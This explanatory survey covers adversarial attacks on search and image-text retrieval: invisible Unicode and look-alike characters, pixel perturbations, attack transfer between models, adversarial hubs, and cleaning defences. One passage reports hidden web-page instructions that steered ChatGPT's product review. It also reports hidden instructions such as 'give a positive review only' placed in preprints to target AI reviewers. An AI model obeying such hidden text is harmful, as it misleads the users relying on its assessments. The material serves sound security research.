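Comparing the 69% accuracy for text with the results for images would be misleading, because the image experiments generally gave people an original to compare with and the two main text experiments did not.

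| | Original available | Altered version alone |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Laidlaw and colleagues: same or different? Sen and colleagues: when is the change just noticeable? | not tested for suspicion |
| Text | *A Geometry-Inspired Attack*: how similar are these two texts? | Morris and colleagues, Dyrmishi and colleagues: has a computer altered this? |

*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) comes closest to the image experiments. It showed people original texts beside altered versions, with pairs of identical texts as a control. The researchers believe that the length of the film reviews made it harder for people to tell whether two were identical. A word-by-word comparison would reveal every visible edit, but few readers compare two long reviews that carefully.

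*A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) calls most of its altered texts "humanly imperceptible" because people gave 77% of the news items and 84% of the sentence pairs the correct label. These results suggest that the meaning usually survived, but the term is confusing because a reader could label a text correctly and still notice clumsy wording. In the same study, people rated the altered texts slightly less fluent than the originals.

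None of these studies tests images and text under the same protocol. A fair experiment would use the same retrieval task and attack goal for both. Each participant would judge whether an item looks altered by itself and whether it differs from the original. Both parts would also include unaltered items, since people suspected about a fifth of the ordinary reviews.

I expect altered images to do better than altered text on both questions at a budget of 2/255. At 16/255 the answer is less clear, because a carefully chosen synonym may look more natural than a sky full of coloured noise. Someone who compared either one closely with its original would probably detect the change.

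All these rates come from people who knew they were in an experiment, and in most cases they had been told to look for changes. A shopper scrolling through search results has no such warning and is likely to miss more changes, whether the attacker altered the photograph or the description.

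## Can text be altered without any visible trace?

Text can be altered without a visible trace because a computer stores text as numbers, and different numbers can produce the same text on the screen. Most attackers who edit text do make visible changes, even if readers miss them. Golan and colleagues write that "any modified word or character is humanly perceptible", which is true of the word replacements they studied.

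### Several ways to store one word

Unicode, the standard for nearly all text on the web, gives each character a number called a code point, and a font supplies the shape to draw. Letters from different alphabets can have the same shape but different code points. For example, the Latin "a" is number 97, and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it is 1072. Some code points are invisible because they only control the layout of the surrounding text.

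*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes four kinds of edit that exploit this. The table shows each one applied to the word "dog".

| Edit | Stored code points |
|---|---|
| None | 100, 111, 103 |
| Invisible character: a zero-width space after the "d" | 100, 8203, 111, 103 |
| Look-alikes: a Cyrillic letter for "d" and a Greek one for "o" | 1281, 959, 103 |
| Reordering: the letters backwards, between two direction controls | 8238, 103, 111, 100, 8236 |
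| Deletion: an extra "x" and a backspace | 100, 120, 8, 111, 103 |

Direction controls let Hebrew and Arabic, which run from right to left, share a line with English. In one of the paper's examples, a reader sees "Send money to account 1234", but the account number is stored as 4321 and appears that way in the French translation. Deletion is the least useful of the four on the web, because most browsers leave visible traces of it.

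### From code points to an embedding

A tokenizer reads the stored numbers, not the shapes on the screen. It converts the first row to "dog". In the second row, the hidden character may split the word into "d" and "og", with one or more extra tokens between them. The look-alikes may not match any familiar word, in which case the tokenizer outputs single letters, fragments of their codes or an "unknown" token.

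The encoder therefore starts from different token vectors and computes a different embedding. In the toy search for "a dog on a beach", suppose a hidden character moved the query embedding from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.96, 0.28). The shoe advertisement would score 0.96 and the dog photograph 0.94, so the advertisement would rank first.

Some tokenizers happen to protect models from invisible characters. These characters had no effect on three of the models in *Bad Characters*, two of which were versions of BERT. BERT's standard tokenizer deletes them before splitting the text into words, which probably explains the result.

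*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) tests an encoder without this protection. Like a retriever, it reads a text in one pass, but it then picks one of several named options instead of searching. Adding a zero-width space after every character made it lose 72% of the answers it had previously got right. Replacing every letter that has a Cyrillic look-alike made it lose 57%, but replacing only a tenth of the letters made it lose 5.7%. Across 16 kinds of character edit, the damage closely tracked the increase in the number of tokens (rank correlation 0.96).

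Large language models sometimes handle invisible characters better. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible characters after every character of school mathematics problems, which turned "the" into six tokens.

| Invisible characters after each visible one | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% correct | 95.6% correct |
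| 1 | 88.5% | 57.5% |
| 3 | 70.6% | 2.2% |

When the researchers put one invisible character after each visible one, telling Qwen to remove the noise first raised its accuracy to 72.8%. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models also recognize many look-alikes and restore the original character, but miss others. A retriever's encoder can't write out a corrected copy of the text first, so it may be less able to recover.

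Finding damaging edits takes little effort. Boucher and colleagues used an evolutionary search that keeps the best of 32 candidates over at most ten rounds and needs only the model's outputs. With five edits, they could get a chosen answer from a sentence-comparison model up to 80% of the time. Without edits, the figure would be about 33%, since one of the three possible targets was already the model's answer. With ten edits, their attacks worked about as well as five earlier attacks that leave visible changes. An attacker can also keep adding invisible characters without making the text look any worse, which isn't possible with synonyms or typos.

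### What invisible edits did to search results

In 2021, a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results. The same words with 250 invisible joiners returned none.

Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, followed this up with a systematic test. They made altered copies of Simple Wikipedia, an encyclopedia of 224,219 short articles in plain English. They indexed all of it in Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, and put 100 articles online for Google and Bing to index. They measured three things:

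- **Hiding:** an ordinary query fails to bring up the altered page.
- **Surfacing:** a query with the same alteration does bring it up.
- **Disruption:** the share of the usual results that disappear when someone alters the query.

The table shows results for hiding on the test site and for disruption on the open web, the latter using questions with nine random edits. Each figure is relative to the same test with unaltered text.

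| Edit | Google: hiding | Bing: hiding | Google: disruption | Bing: disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 100% | 98% | 68% | 87% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% | 98% | 21% | 61% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 98% | 2% | 86% |
| Look-alikes | 100% | 98% | 77% | 88% |
| Reordering | 100% | 77% | 99% | 98% |

Elasticsearch found almost none of the altered pages from an ordinary query, whichever edit the researchers used. It nearly always found the page when the query had the same alteration, except with zero-width spaces. On Google, look-alike characters and reordering worked best for surfacing pages. Bing's surfacing results are less clear because it had indexed fewer pages.

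The edits also affected two chatbots that search the web, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard. Look-alike characters or reordering in the question changed at least 93% of the sources the chatbots cited, while the other edits changed 18% to 40%.

An attacker could use hiding to keep a document public but hard to find. *Bad Characters* gives the example of a company that masks bad news in its financial filings. Surfacing works only if the victim searches for the altered text. Suppose a fraudster builds websites praising an unproven drug, makes the same invisible edit to every mention of its name, and then advertises the drug on social media using the edited name. Anyone who copies the name from the post into a search engine finds mainly the fraudster's sites, but anyone who types it gets the ordinary results.

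These attacks therefore don't make a text come up for a query that someone types normally, whereas doctoring a photograph can. An attacker might manage this against a retriever that compares embeddings, by trying many invisible edits and keeping those that raise the text's similarity to a chosen query, but neither study tested that.

Google may have fixed part of the problem between the two studies. Joiners made it return no results before the researchers reported the flaw, but had almost no effect in the 2023 tests. No one seems to have published a retest of Google, Bing or Elasticsearch since then, so the table may be out of date.

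### Text that the page hides

Website owners can also hide ordinary text by making it white on a white background, shrinking it to nothing or placing it beyond the edge of the screen. They were doing this in the 1990s to stuff pages with popular search terms. Google's spam policies forbid it when the purpose is to manipulate rankings, but allow text hidden for good reasons, such as the contents of a collapsed menu or a description for blind users. A search engine therefore can't simply ignore all hidden text.

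Hidden text removes the main limit on a text attacker. The passages that Ben-Tov and Sharif planted in a search index ended in optimized text that a reader might find suspicious. On a web page, an attacker could hide that part and use as many tokens as the retriever can process. Removing strange characters wouldn't prevent this, because the hidden text can consist entirely of normal letters.

People now also use hidden text to instruct AI systems. In December 2024, *The Guardian* tested ChatGPT's search tool on a fake product page for a camera. When the page included hidden instructions to give a favourable review, ChatGPT's assessment was entirely positive, even if the page displayed negative reviews. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei* found instructions such as "give a positive review only" hidden in white or tiny type in 17 research preprints. They were apparently aimed at reviewers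 who use AI.

Such instructions can also consist of invisible characters. One method uses two zero-width characters as the 0 and 1 of a binary code. Another uses Unicode's tag characters, an invisible set that mirrors the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five leading language models on both methods. OpenAI's models were more likely to decode the binary code, while Anthropic's were more likely to decode the tags.

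A search index may also contain captions, tags and alternative text that visitors rarely see. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, attacked multimodal retrieval through this text alone and left every image unchanged. The system they describe combines two similarities:

score = α · (similarity of query and image) + (1 − α) · (similarity of query and caption)

The researchers had a language model write false captions, discarded those that didn't match the image well enough, and chose the one closest to the query. On one set of questions, the false caption ranked first more than 35% of the time with every retriever they tested. On another, it ranked in the top two up to 90% of the time. The captions were ordinary sentences that a moderator could read, so the attack depends on nobody checking them.

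### How to clean the text

A search engine can defend itself against invisible characters by cleaning each text before the tokenizer reads it. A common first step is NFKC, a Unicode procedure that replaces many variants of a character with a standard form. It handles some edits but not others:

| Stored text | After NFKC |
|---|---|
| "dog" in the extra-wide letters used with East Asian scripts | ordinary "dog" |
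| "dog" with a zero-width space | unchanged |
| "dog" with Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes | unchanged |
| "10²" | "102" |

The last row is a side effect that changes the meaning. The middle rows need separate steps.

Deleting invisible characters usually restores the text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-written text, recovered the original, byte for byte, from 97% of documents with added zero-width characters. The other 3% differed only because NFKC, a form of Unicode normalization, also changed characters that were in the original.

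But some languages need these characters. As *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains, the zero-width non-joiner stops two letters from connecting. Persian uses it inside many common words. The zero-width joiner does the opposite in several Indian scripts. It also combines emoji, so deleting it can split a family emoji into separate people. To avoid damaging what users see, a search engine can display the original text and clean only the copy it searches, applying the same rules to queries. It could also keep joiners only where they have a purpose, as the rules for internet domain names do.

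Undoing look-alike substitutions requires a table that maps each look-alike to the letter it imitates. *Attacking Only Half the Data* used 47 pairs, which restored the detectors to between 86% and 104% of their normal performance against its own look-alike attack. The Unicode Consortium publishes much longer lists, but they're designed for comparing strings, not rewriting them. One of its tables treats "m" as equivalent to "rn", so rewriting text with it would turn "modern" into "rnodern", which an encoder would hardly recognize.

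Converting lookalike letters with a table can also damage real Russian or Greek text. A cleaning program may therefore convert a Cyrillic letter only when the rest of the word is Latin, but an attacker can evade this rule by replacing every letter in the word. For example, the Russian word for "litter" looks exactly like the English word "cop".

Khan and P compared a narrow cleaner with a broad one. The narrow cleaner removed zero-width spaces and converted Cyrillic look-alikes. The broad one also applied NFKC normalization, removed other invisible characters and converted Greek look-alikes. They tested both on character tricks that the narrow cleaner's rules hadn't been based on.

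| Defence | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| None | 34.9% |
| Narrow cleaner | 23.7% |
| Broad cleaner | 1.5% |

Neither cleaner reduced accuracy on unaltered text. The broad cleaner had an advantage because its designers knew which kinds of attack they would test. Extra training on texts with character edits was a poor substitute for cleaning, reducing the losses by only 3.7 percentage points.

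*Bad Characters* tested a more general defence, which draws the text as an image and reads it back with optical character recognition. The defence blocked every attack with invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most attacks with look-alikes. But the recognition software made mistakes on ordinary text, which lowered the usual score for translation quality by 6.2%. It would also leave out white text on a white background if applied to a whole web page.

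### Why pixels have no equivalent

Cleaning works because every invisible variant of a text can have the same standard, or canonical, form. Let N be the cleaning procedure and f the encoder. If N(x′) = N(x), then

f(N(x′)) = f(N(x))

The altered text gets exactly the same embedding as the original, however good the attacker's search was. This only requires the cleaner to recognize every invisible character, and Unicode has a finite number of them.

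Compiling that list takes some care. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) checked the 235 code points that Unicode classes as control or format characters. It found that 130 were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, but cautions that some may show up in other programs. A cleaner that removed all 235 would still miss the characters Zhuo and colleagues used, because Unicode puts those in a different category. A defender can close this gap permanently by adding them to the list.

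No useful procedure can do the same for small changes to pixels. Suppose that N returned the same image for any two images whose colour values differ by at most 8. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so at most 32 such changes can turn any photograph into any other of the same size. N's result would stay the same at each step, so N would have to return the same image for every photograph of that size.

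A cleaner that rounds every colour value down to a multiple of 16 erases the difference between 120 and 125. But 127 becomes 112 while 128 stays at 128, so a change of one level becomes a change of 16. Rounding may still weaken an attack, but it can't guarantee that the cleaned image will have its original embedding.

Look-alike letters fall in between. They form a finite list, but resemblance is a matter of degree and depends on the font. In many fonts, "l" looks like both "1" and "I", and a cleaner that merged all three would confuse some words and numbers. Someone has to decide which pairs are close enough to merge, and an attacker can look for useful pairs that narrowly missed being included.

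Text also loses its canonical form if the search engine stores it as a picture. Some retrievers index screenshots of documents instead of their characters, and *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025) shows that an attacker can manipulate the search results by changing pixels. Drawing the text as a defence doesn't create this weakness, because the search engine makes the image and the attacker controls only the characters.

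## Which input is weaker when the same retriever is attacked through both?

Images and text can be compared directly in a model that matches photographs with captions, because an attacker can alter either one to reach the same goal. Changing the photograph works much better than changing one word of the caption when the attacker has full access to the model. However, changing the word often works better if the attacker builds the changes on one model and uses them against another.

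### The standard test

Most of this research uses Flickr30K, a collection of everyday photographs with five captions each. The test set has 1,000 photographs and 5,000 captions. In image-to-text search, the model ranks the captions for a query photograph, and in text-to-image search, it ranks the photographs for a query caption.

Li and colleagues attack the photograph with PGD, using ten updates and a budget of 8/255, and the caption with BERT-Attack, which can replace one word, choosing from ten candidates. An attack succeeds if a correct match ranked first before it but not afterwards. Searches that the model already got wrong don't count, a rule that Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*. In image-to-text search, any of the five captions is a correct match,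 so the attack has to keep all of them out of first place.

Li and colleagues tested four models. CLIP-ViT and CLIP-CNN are versions of CLIP that encode images with a vision transformer and a convolutional network, respectively. ALBEF and TCL share an architecture but have different training objectives. These two compare embeddings only to make a shortlist, which another network then ranks by processing image and text together.

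With full access to CLIP-ViT, the PGD image attack succeeded in 69.33% of image-to-text searches and the one-word text edit in 28.34%. In text-to-image search, the figures were 84.79% and 39.00%.

The one-word edit does even worse relative to PGD when the attacker wants to push the correct match off the first page of results. In *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), PGD with a budget of only 2/255 removed all the correct captions from the top ten in 41.77% of cases, while the one-word edit did so in 6.71%, about a sixth as often. Replacing a word can push a correct caption out of first place, but it usually leaves a correct caption near the top.

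Zhang, Yi and Sang also found in 2022 that images were easier to attack than text. Against CLIP-ViT, their image attack, with a budget of 2/255, succeeded 56.2% of the time, while their text attack, which replaced one token, succeeded 19.6% of the time. They also noticed that changes to the two inputs may partly cancel if the attacker designs them separately. In one example, an altered photograph fooled ALBEF by itself but not when the text had changed too.

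Co-Attack changes the text first, because words are hard to change in small steps, and then fits the image perturbation to the altered text. On CLIP-ViT, this coordination raised the attack's success rate from 64.0% to 73.8%.

### On another model, the word often does more damage

*Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of how well such attacks transfer between image-text models. In image-to-text search, image perturbations built on CLIP-ViT with a budget of 2/255 succeeded 70.92% of the time against CLIP-ViT and 5.36% against CLIP-CNN. The one-word text edits succeeded 28.34% of the time against CLIP-ViT and 30.40% against CLIP-CNN.

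Li and colleagues found the same reversal at 8/255. Each cell in the table gives PGD's image-to-text success rate, followed by the one-word edit's.

| Built on | Used on ALBEF | Used on TCL | Used on CLIP-ViT | Used on CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 93.74 / 11.57 | 24.03 / 12.64 | 10.67 / 29.33 | 14.05 / 32.69 |
| TCL | 35.77 / 11.89 | 99.37 / 14.54 | 10.18 / 29.69 | 14.81 / 33.46 |
| CLIP-ViT | 3.13 / 9.59 | 4.43 / 11.80 | 69.33 / 28.34 | 13.03 / 30.40 |
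| CLIP-CNN | 2.29 / 9.86 | 4.53 / 12.33 | 5.40 / 27.12 | 89.78 / 30.40 |

PGD works well only when the attacker builds the perturbation on the target model. The one-word edit's success rate depends little on which model the attacker used to build it. Against CLIP-ViT, for example, the edits succeed 27% to 30% of the time whichever model they were built on. Edits built on ALBEF succeed more than twice as often against CLIP-ViT as against ALBEF.

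All but one of the 16 text figures in this table exactly match those of Lu and colleagues, so they may not be a separate measurement. Ren and colleagues report slightly different figures with the same pattern, as do Yu and colleagues. The pattern also appears on MS COCO, a larger collection with 5,000 test photographs, where attacks built on CLIP-ViT succeeded against CLIP-CNN 21.62% of the time with PGD and 44.54% with the one-word edit.

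Transfer between ALBEF and TCL, which share an architecture, is an exception. PGD beats the one-word edit in both directions, though it didn't at an image budget of 2/255, where Lu and colleagues measured only 3.06% from ALBEF to TCL and 6.15% from TCL to ALBEF. For these two models, which input looks weaker depends on the image budget.

The reversal also matters less further down the rankings. When Ren and colleagues used attacks built on CLIP-ViT against ALBEF, the one-word edit removed all the correct captions from the top ten in 0.4% of cases, and PGD did so in 0.1%.

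### Does the perturbation fit only one model?

The reversal may occur because PGD follows a single model's gradient, so its pattern exploits peculiarities that other models don't share. Yu and colleagues tested this by building perturbations for CLIP-ViT on three kinds of image: the original photograph, random noise, and the average of all the photographs in the dataset. The noise and the average contain no recognizable objects.

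When the researchers added these patterns to real photographs, all three kinds fooled CLIP-ViT. On ALBEF and TCL, the patterns built on noise or the average lost more of their effectiveness than those built on the photograph. They stayed more effective on CLIP-CNN, which is more closely related to CLIP-ViT. A pattern that works on a photograph it wasn't designed for must rely partly on how the model responds to images in general. But the published comparison divides each success rate by the rate on CLIP-ViT, so it doesn't show the absolute success rates.

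Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that the adversarial examples around an input span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant fraction of that space. A perturbation in the shared part would transfer from one model to the other, but ordinary PGD does not specifically search there.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that some pixel patterns used to attack image classifiers worked about as well, or only slightly less well, on models they weren't built on. These were universal attacks, in which one pattern has to work on many images, which may have favoured weaknesses that several models share.

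Lu and colleagues identified another cause, which is specific to retrieval. A perturbation may push a photograph away from one of its captions on the source model but leave it close to another caption on the target model. They altered photographs and captions separately, using ALBEF as the source model. In between 42% and 47% of the cases that succeeded on ALBEF, the attack failed on another model and a different correct caption contributed to the failure.

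### Does the new word remove real meaning?

The one-word edit may transfer so well because it changes the caption's meaning. If "a dog on a beach" becomes "a man on a beach", any good retriever should stop matching the caption with the photograph of the dog, but the test would still count this as a successful attack.

Little in the test prevents such edits. BERT suggests words that fit the sentence, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *HQA-VLAttack* that both "love" and "hate" fit between "I" and "you". Li and colleagues describe the altered captions as keeping their original meaning, but Ren and colleagues note that earlier attacks limited how many words could change but not what the new words meant.

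The table supports this explanation, since the loss of a word like "dog" should affect every model whichever one the attacker used. So does an experiment by Ren and colleagues, who took photographs and captions that Lu and colleagues' method had altered using ALBEF, and tested them on CLIP-ViT:

| Treatment of the altered word | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Left in place | 32.39% |
| Replaced with a random string | 30.31% |
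| Deleted | 27.85% |

Deleting the attacker's word did not undo most of the attack, which suggests that the word alone did not cause most of the damage. The remaining damage must come from the missing original word, the altered photograph or both. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, but PGD alone succeeded only 8.34% of the time with the same budget.

Ren and colleagues also changed how the attack chooses its word. BERT-Attack normally picks the word whose removal changes the caption's embedding most. Their version instead compares the shortened caption with the photograph, which should favour words for things visible in it. Their full attack succeeded 52.52% of the time when transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, compared with 37.81% for the best earlier method they tested. This fits the idea of lost meaning, although they made other changes to the attack.

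Other evidence suggests that lost meaning isn't the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues replaced BERT's suggestions with words chosen using word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. Their attack then succeeded more often when transferred from ALBEF to TCL, although edits that preserve meaning should have weakened it. But their threshold for a synonym was loose, and their lists of candidates could be longer than BERT's list of ten.

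*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes an attack that made CLIP return irrelevant images from MS COCO by changing only one or two characters of a query, under rules meant to preserve the query's meaning. CLIP's text encoder therefore seems to be vulnerable in its own right, even to changes that leave the query understandable to a person.

A better test would have people judge whether each altered caption still describes its photograph, then measure transfer separately for the captions that do and those that don't. If the edits rarely transferred when the caption was still accurate, lost meaning would explain most of the reversal. If they transferred equally well in both groups, the models would have to share a weakness in how they process text.

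The experiment also needs an image edit that removes content, such as painting sand over the dog. If this edit transferred just as well as replacing the word "dog" does, the important difference would be whether an edit removes content, not whether the attacker changes the image or the text.

### How newer attacks recover their strength

Lu and colleagues improved transfer by making the photograph's perturbation work against all five captions and at five image sizes. Their method is called SGA. Li and colleagues go further with SADCA, which works like this:

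1. Choose 20 photographs and 20 captions at random that don't match the pair under attack. These are the negative examples.
2. Replace one word in each of the photograph's captions, making the captions less similar to the photograph and more similar to the negative photographs.
3. Update the photograph ten times. For each update, compute the gradient from ten random crops, each covering 40% to 80% of the image. The attack enlarges each crop and applies a random change such as a rotation or a flip.
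4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been five rounds, so that each input's changes take account of the other's.

In a simplified form, step 3 minimizes this loss:

L(x′) = Σ cos(f(x′), tₘ) − 0.2 Σ cos(f(x′), nₖ)

Here f is the image encoder, tₘ are the embeddings of the photograph's captions, and nₖ are the embeddings of the 20 negative captions. The full version also includes the altered captions, joined in pairs.

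The crops help because a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions will fail on most of them. The negative examples address a different problem, which Liu and colleagues also noticed: an attack can lower the right caption's similarity to the photograph without changing its rank. Suppose the right caption has a similarity of 0.30 and the best wrong one has 0.25. If an attack lowers both by 0.10, the right caption still ranks first. Pulling the photograph toward wrong captions makes one of them more likely to overtake the right one.

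The table shows how much the random changes contribute, using Li and colleagues' image-to-text success rates against ALBEF for attacks built on CLIP-ViT. The random changes in the SGA rows come from an existing method called SIA.

| Attack | Image updates | Random image changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 10 | no | 22.42% |
| SGA | 50 | no | 21.17% |
| SGA | 10 | yes | 44.94% |
| SGA | 50 | yes | 54.33% |
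| SADCA | 50 | yes | 87.07% |

More updates alone don't help, much as Tao, Dai and colleagues found with image classifiers. Adding random changes doubles the success rate. All the SGA versions alter the captions with the same method, so the rise from about 22% to 54% comes mainly from better image perturbations. Plain PGD therefore underestimates how vulnerable images are to transferred attacks.

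Yu and colleagues instead remove the part of the gradient that seems specific to the source model. They build a second perturbation on the average photograph with a little noise added, and use it to compute a reference gradient r. If g is the ordinary gradient, the corrected direction is

d = g − 0.9 · (max(g · r, 0) / ‖r‖²) · r

The attack subtracts 90% of what g has in common with r and also changes one word of the caption. When it was built on CLIP-ViT with only eight image updates, it succeeded against ALBEF in 61.52% of image-to-text searches and against CLIP-CNN in 83.01%.

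SADCA attacks built on CLIP-ViT succeeded against the other three models 87% to 98% of the time across both search directions. In image-to-text search on ALBEF, they removed every correct caption from the top ten in 68.4% of cases. The source model still matters, since SADCA attacks built on CLIP-CNN put a wrong caption first on ALBEF only 49.43% of the time.

These SADCA results all come from altering both inputs, so they can't show which is weaker. Li and colleagues tested only the image by altering photographs using ALBEF and giving them to BLIP, which wrote captions with no other input. BLIP's CIDEr score, a standard measure of how closely captions resemble human ones, fell from 133.3 to 50.3. Altering images alone can therefore seriously impair another model. However, BLIP and ALBEF have some of the same designers, and the attack might transfer less well to a less closely related model.

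### Limits of the comparison

By the earlier bit counts, an attacker has nearly 90,000 times as many bits of control over the photograph as over a short caption. PGD's higher success rate on CLIP-ViT therefore doesn't prove that images would be weaker than text under equal conditions.

Caption length also matters. In a 12-word caption, one word can be the only mention of the photograph's subject. A 200-word product description would probably name the subject several times, so replacing one word should do less damage. But an attacker who wrote the description could change far more than one word.

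The test also gives attackers more control over the search than a real attacker usually has. In text-to-image search, the caption is the query, which someone else usually types, so the attacker can't edit it. Liu and colleagues' formal definition of success also assumes altered versions of every photograph and caption in the collection, whereas a dishonest seller controls only a few items.

All four models date from 2021 or 2022, and newer encoders may respond differently. The attacks only demote a correct match. Attacks that promote a chosen item, as an adversarial hub does for many queries, may transfer differently.

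Li and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, but on a different task. They showed each model an altered photograph and asked whether it matched an altered caption, allowing only "yes" or "no". The models did not search a collection or rank results.

| Model | Error rate, unaltered pairs | Error rate, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.88% | 78.61% |
| Claude 4.5 | 21.80% | 79.02% |
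| GPT-4o-mini | 15.00% | 79.12% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 6.96% | 52.06% |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 made mistakes on more than a fifth of the unaltered pairs, so the attack added about 55 and 57 percentage points, not 79. Some of the added errors may be correct answers. If the attacker has replaced "dog" with "man" in a caption, a model is right to answer that the photograph doesn't show a man on a beach, but the test presumably counts this as a success for the attack. Testing the models on the altered photographs with the original captions would show how much of the increase comes from the images.

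## How many searches can one planted image or passage capture?

An attacker who adds a new page to a search index has no original to stay close to, so the page only has to carry the attacker's message and be what Gilmer and colleagues call non-suspicious. The attacker can start from any picture or write a new passage. *Vis-Poison* (2026) describes an attack on systems that look up pictures to answer questions. The attack changes what a picture shows rather than adding faint noise. One AI model reads the question, a real picture that supports the right answer, and the attacker's false answer, then writes an editing instruction. An image editor carries it out, and a third model checks that the result supports the false answer. If the question was how many arches a bridge has, the edit might add an arch. This change is large by any pixel norm, but few people would suspect it.

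An edited picture of a bridge still comes up mainly in searches for bridges. To reach people searching for something else, the attacker has to move the picture's embedding.

### How one image comes to match thousands of captions

An adversarial hub has to score well for queries that the attacker hasn't seen. Zhang and colleagues start with 100 sample queries and average their embeddings. Let these embeddings be q₁ to qₙ, and let g be the embedding of the attacker's image, all with length 1. The image's average score over the sample is

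(g · q₁ + … + g · qₙ) / n = g · c, where c = (q₁ + … + qₙ) / n

This equals ‖c‖ cos(g, c). The length of c doesn't depend on the image, so turning the image's embedding toward c always raises its average score. PGD can do this with the loss cos(f(x′), c), where f is the image encoder. Each update then has one target instead of 100, so it takes about as much compute as an update in an attack on a single query.

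To come first in a search, the image has to score higher than the right answer to that query, so a high average score isn't enough. Suppose three unrelated queries have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An image with the embedding (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each. The attacker's image comes first in all three searches if the right photographs score 0.50, but in none if they score 0.90.

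Searches for photographs with captions are closer to the first case. The table gives average cosines in ImageBind, a Meta model that embeds six kinds of input in one space.

| Pair | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| A random photograph and a caption | 0.014 |
| Two random captions | 0.219 |
| A photograph and its own caption | 0.311 |
| The attacker's hub and a caption | 0.392 |
| The center of all the captions and a caption | 0.454 |

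ImageBind's training pulls matching pairs together, but photographs and captions still occupy different regions of the space, so a typical caption is not very close even to its own photograph. Captions also have a lot in common with one another, so their center stays fairly close to all of them however many there are. The hub doesn't reach the center, but it gets close enough to score higher than the right photograph in most searches.

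Zhang and colleagues tested this on 5,000 photographs from MS COCO and their 25,000 captions. They made each hub from a randomly chosen photograph, using 1,000 PGD updates and a budget of 16/255, and added one hub at a time. They repeated the test with 100 hubs for each of four models. These included OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, with two different image encoders, and AudioCLIP, which extends CLIP to sound.

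| Model | Right photograph first, without the hub | Right photograph first, with the hub | Hub first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% |
| OpenCLIP-ResNet-50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% |

In a test on ImageBind, the planted image, or hub, came first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions. Some ordinary photographs also come up too often, which researchers call natural hubness, but the most frequent of these came first for only 102 captions. Each photograph has five captions, so a perfect retriever would rank it first for only those five.

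The hub takes up only one place in each list of results. With ImageBind, the right photograph was in the top ten in 81.0% of searches before the attack and 79.8% after it. A person who looks past the first result will usually still find what they wanted, unless the attacker plants several hubs.

The method also works on sound. A slightly altered recording of a barking dog came up for unrelated captions such as "A classical concert". In a collection of 816 recordings, one hub came first in 52% of text searches with ImageBind and 58% with AudioCLIP.

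### How visible is the hub?

The budget of 16/255 is well above the levels at which people noticed attack patterns in the experiments by Sen and colleagues. A smaller budget weakens the attack, although the hub remains powerful:

| Budget | Hub first (ImageBind) |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 62.8% |
| 16/255 | 85.1% |
| 32/255 | 90.5% |
| 64/255 | 91.5% |

The smallest budget in this test was 8/255, so the test doesn't show how well a hub would do if careful viewers couldn't detect it. A seller may not need a hub that subtle, because people are used to grainy and heavily compressed product photographs, and the noise leaves the product recognizable and any slogan readable. Zhang and colleagues distinguish hubs that carry a message, like the seller's, from hubs meant only to disrupt the search engine. An attacker who only wants disruption can ignore the budget and plant pure noise.

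### When the hub captures fewer searches

The hub is much weaker when people search with a photograph instead of a caption. Zhang and colleagues used 5,724 bird photographs to search a collection of 200, one for each species. With OpenCLIP-ViT, the adversarial hub came first in 4.1% of searches (about 235), only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub. The natural hub's total also includes searches for which it was a correct answer, about 28 on average. The adversarial hub reached the top ten in 90.7% of searches, but the top ten is a twentieth of such a small collection.

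The attacker had the same continuous control over pixels and the same budget as in the caption searches. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the images the hub has to outrank. Photographs cluster with other photographs, so two pictures of the same species probably have a much higher cosine than a picture and its caption. A hub in the middle of the queries then isn't close enough to any of them to rank first. This explanation is a conjecture, since the two tests also used different photographs, but it suggests that much of the hub's success comes from the gap between images and text.

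The attacker also needs to know roughly what people search for. When Zhang and colleagues built hubs from captions of short videos, the hubs ranked first for 35.8% of the MS COCO captions, compared with 10.6% for hubs built from captions of sound recordings and 4.8% for those built for the bird collection. About 100 sample queries are enough if they resemble the real ones, and adding more hardly helps. Aiming at the single most central query instead of the average of the samples reduced the success rate from 85.1% to 11.8%.

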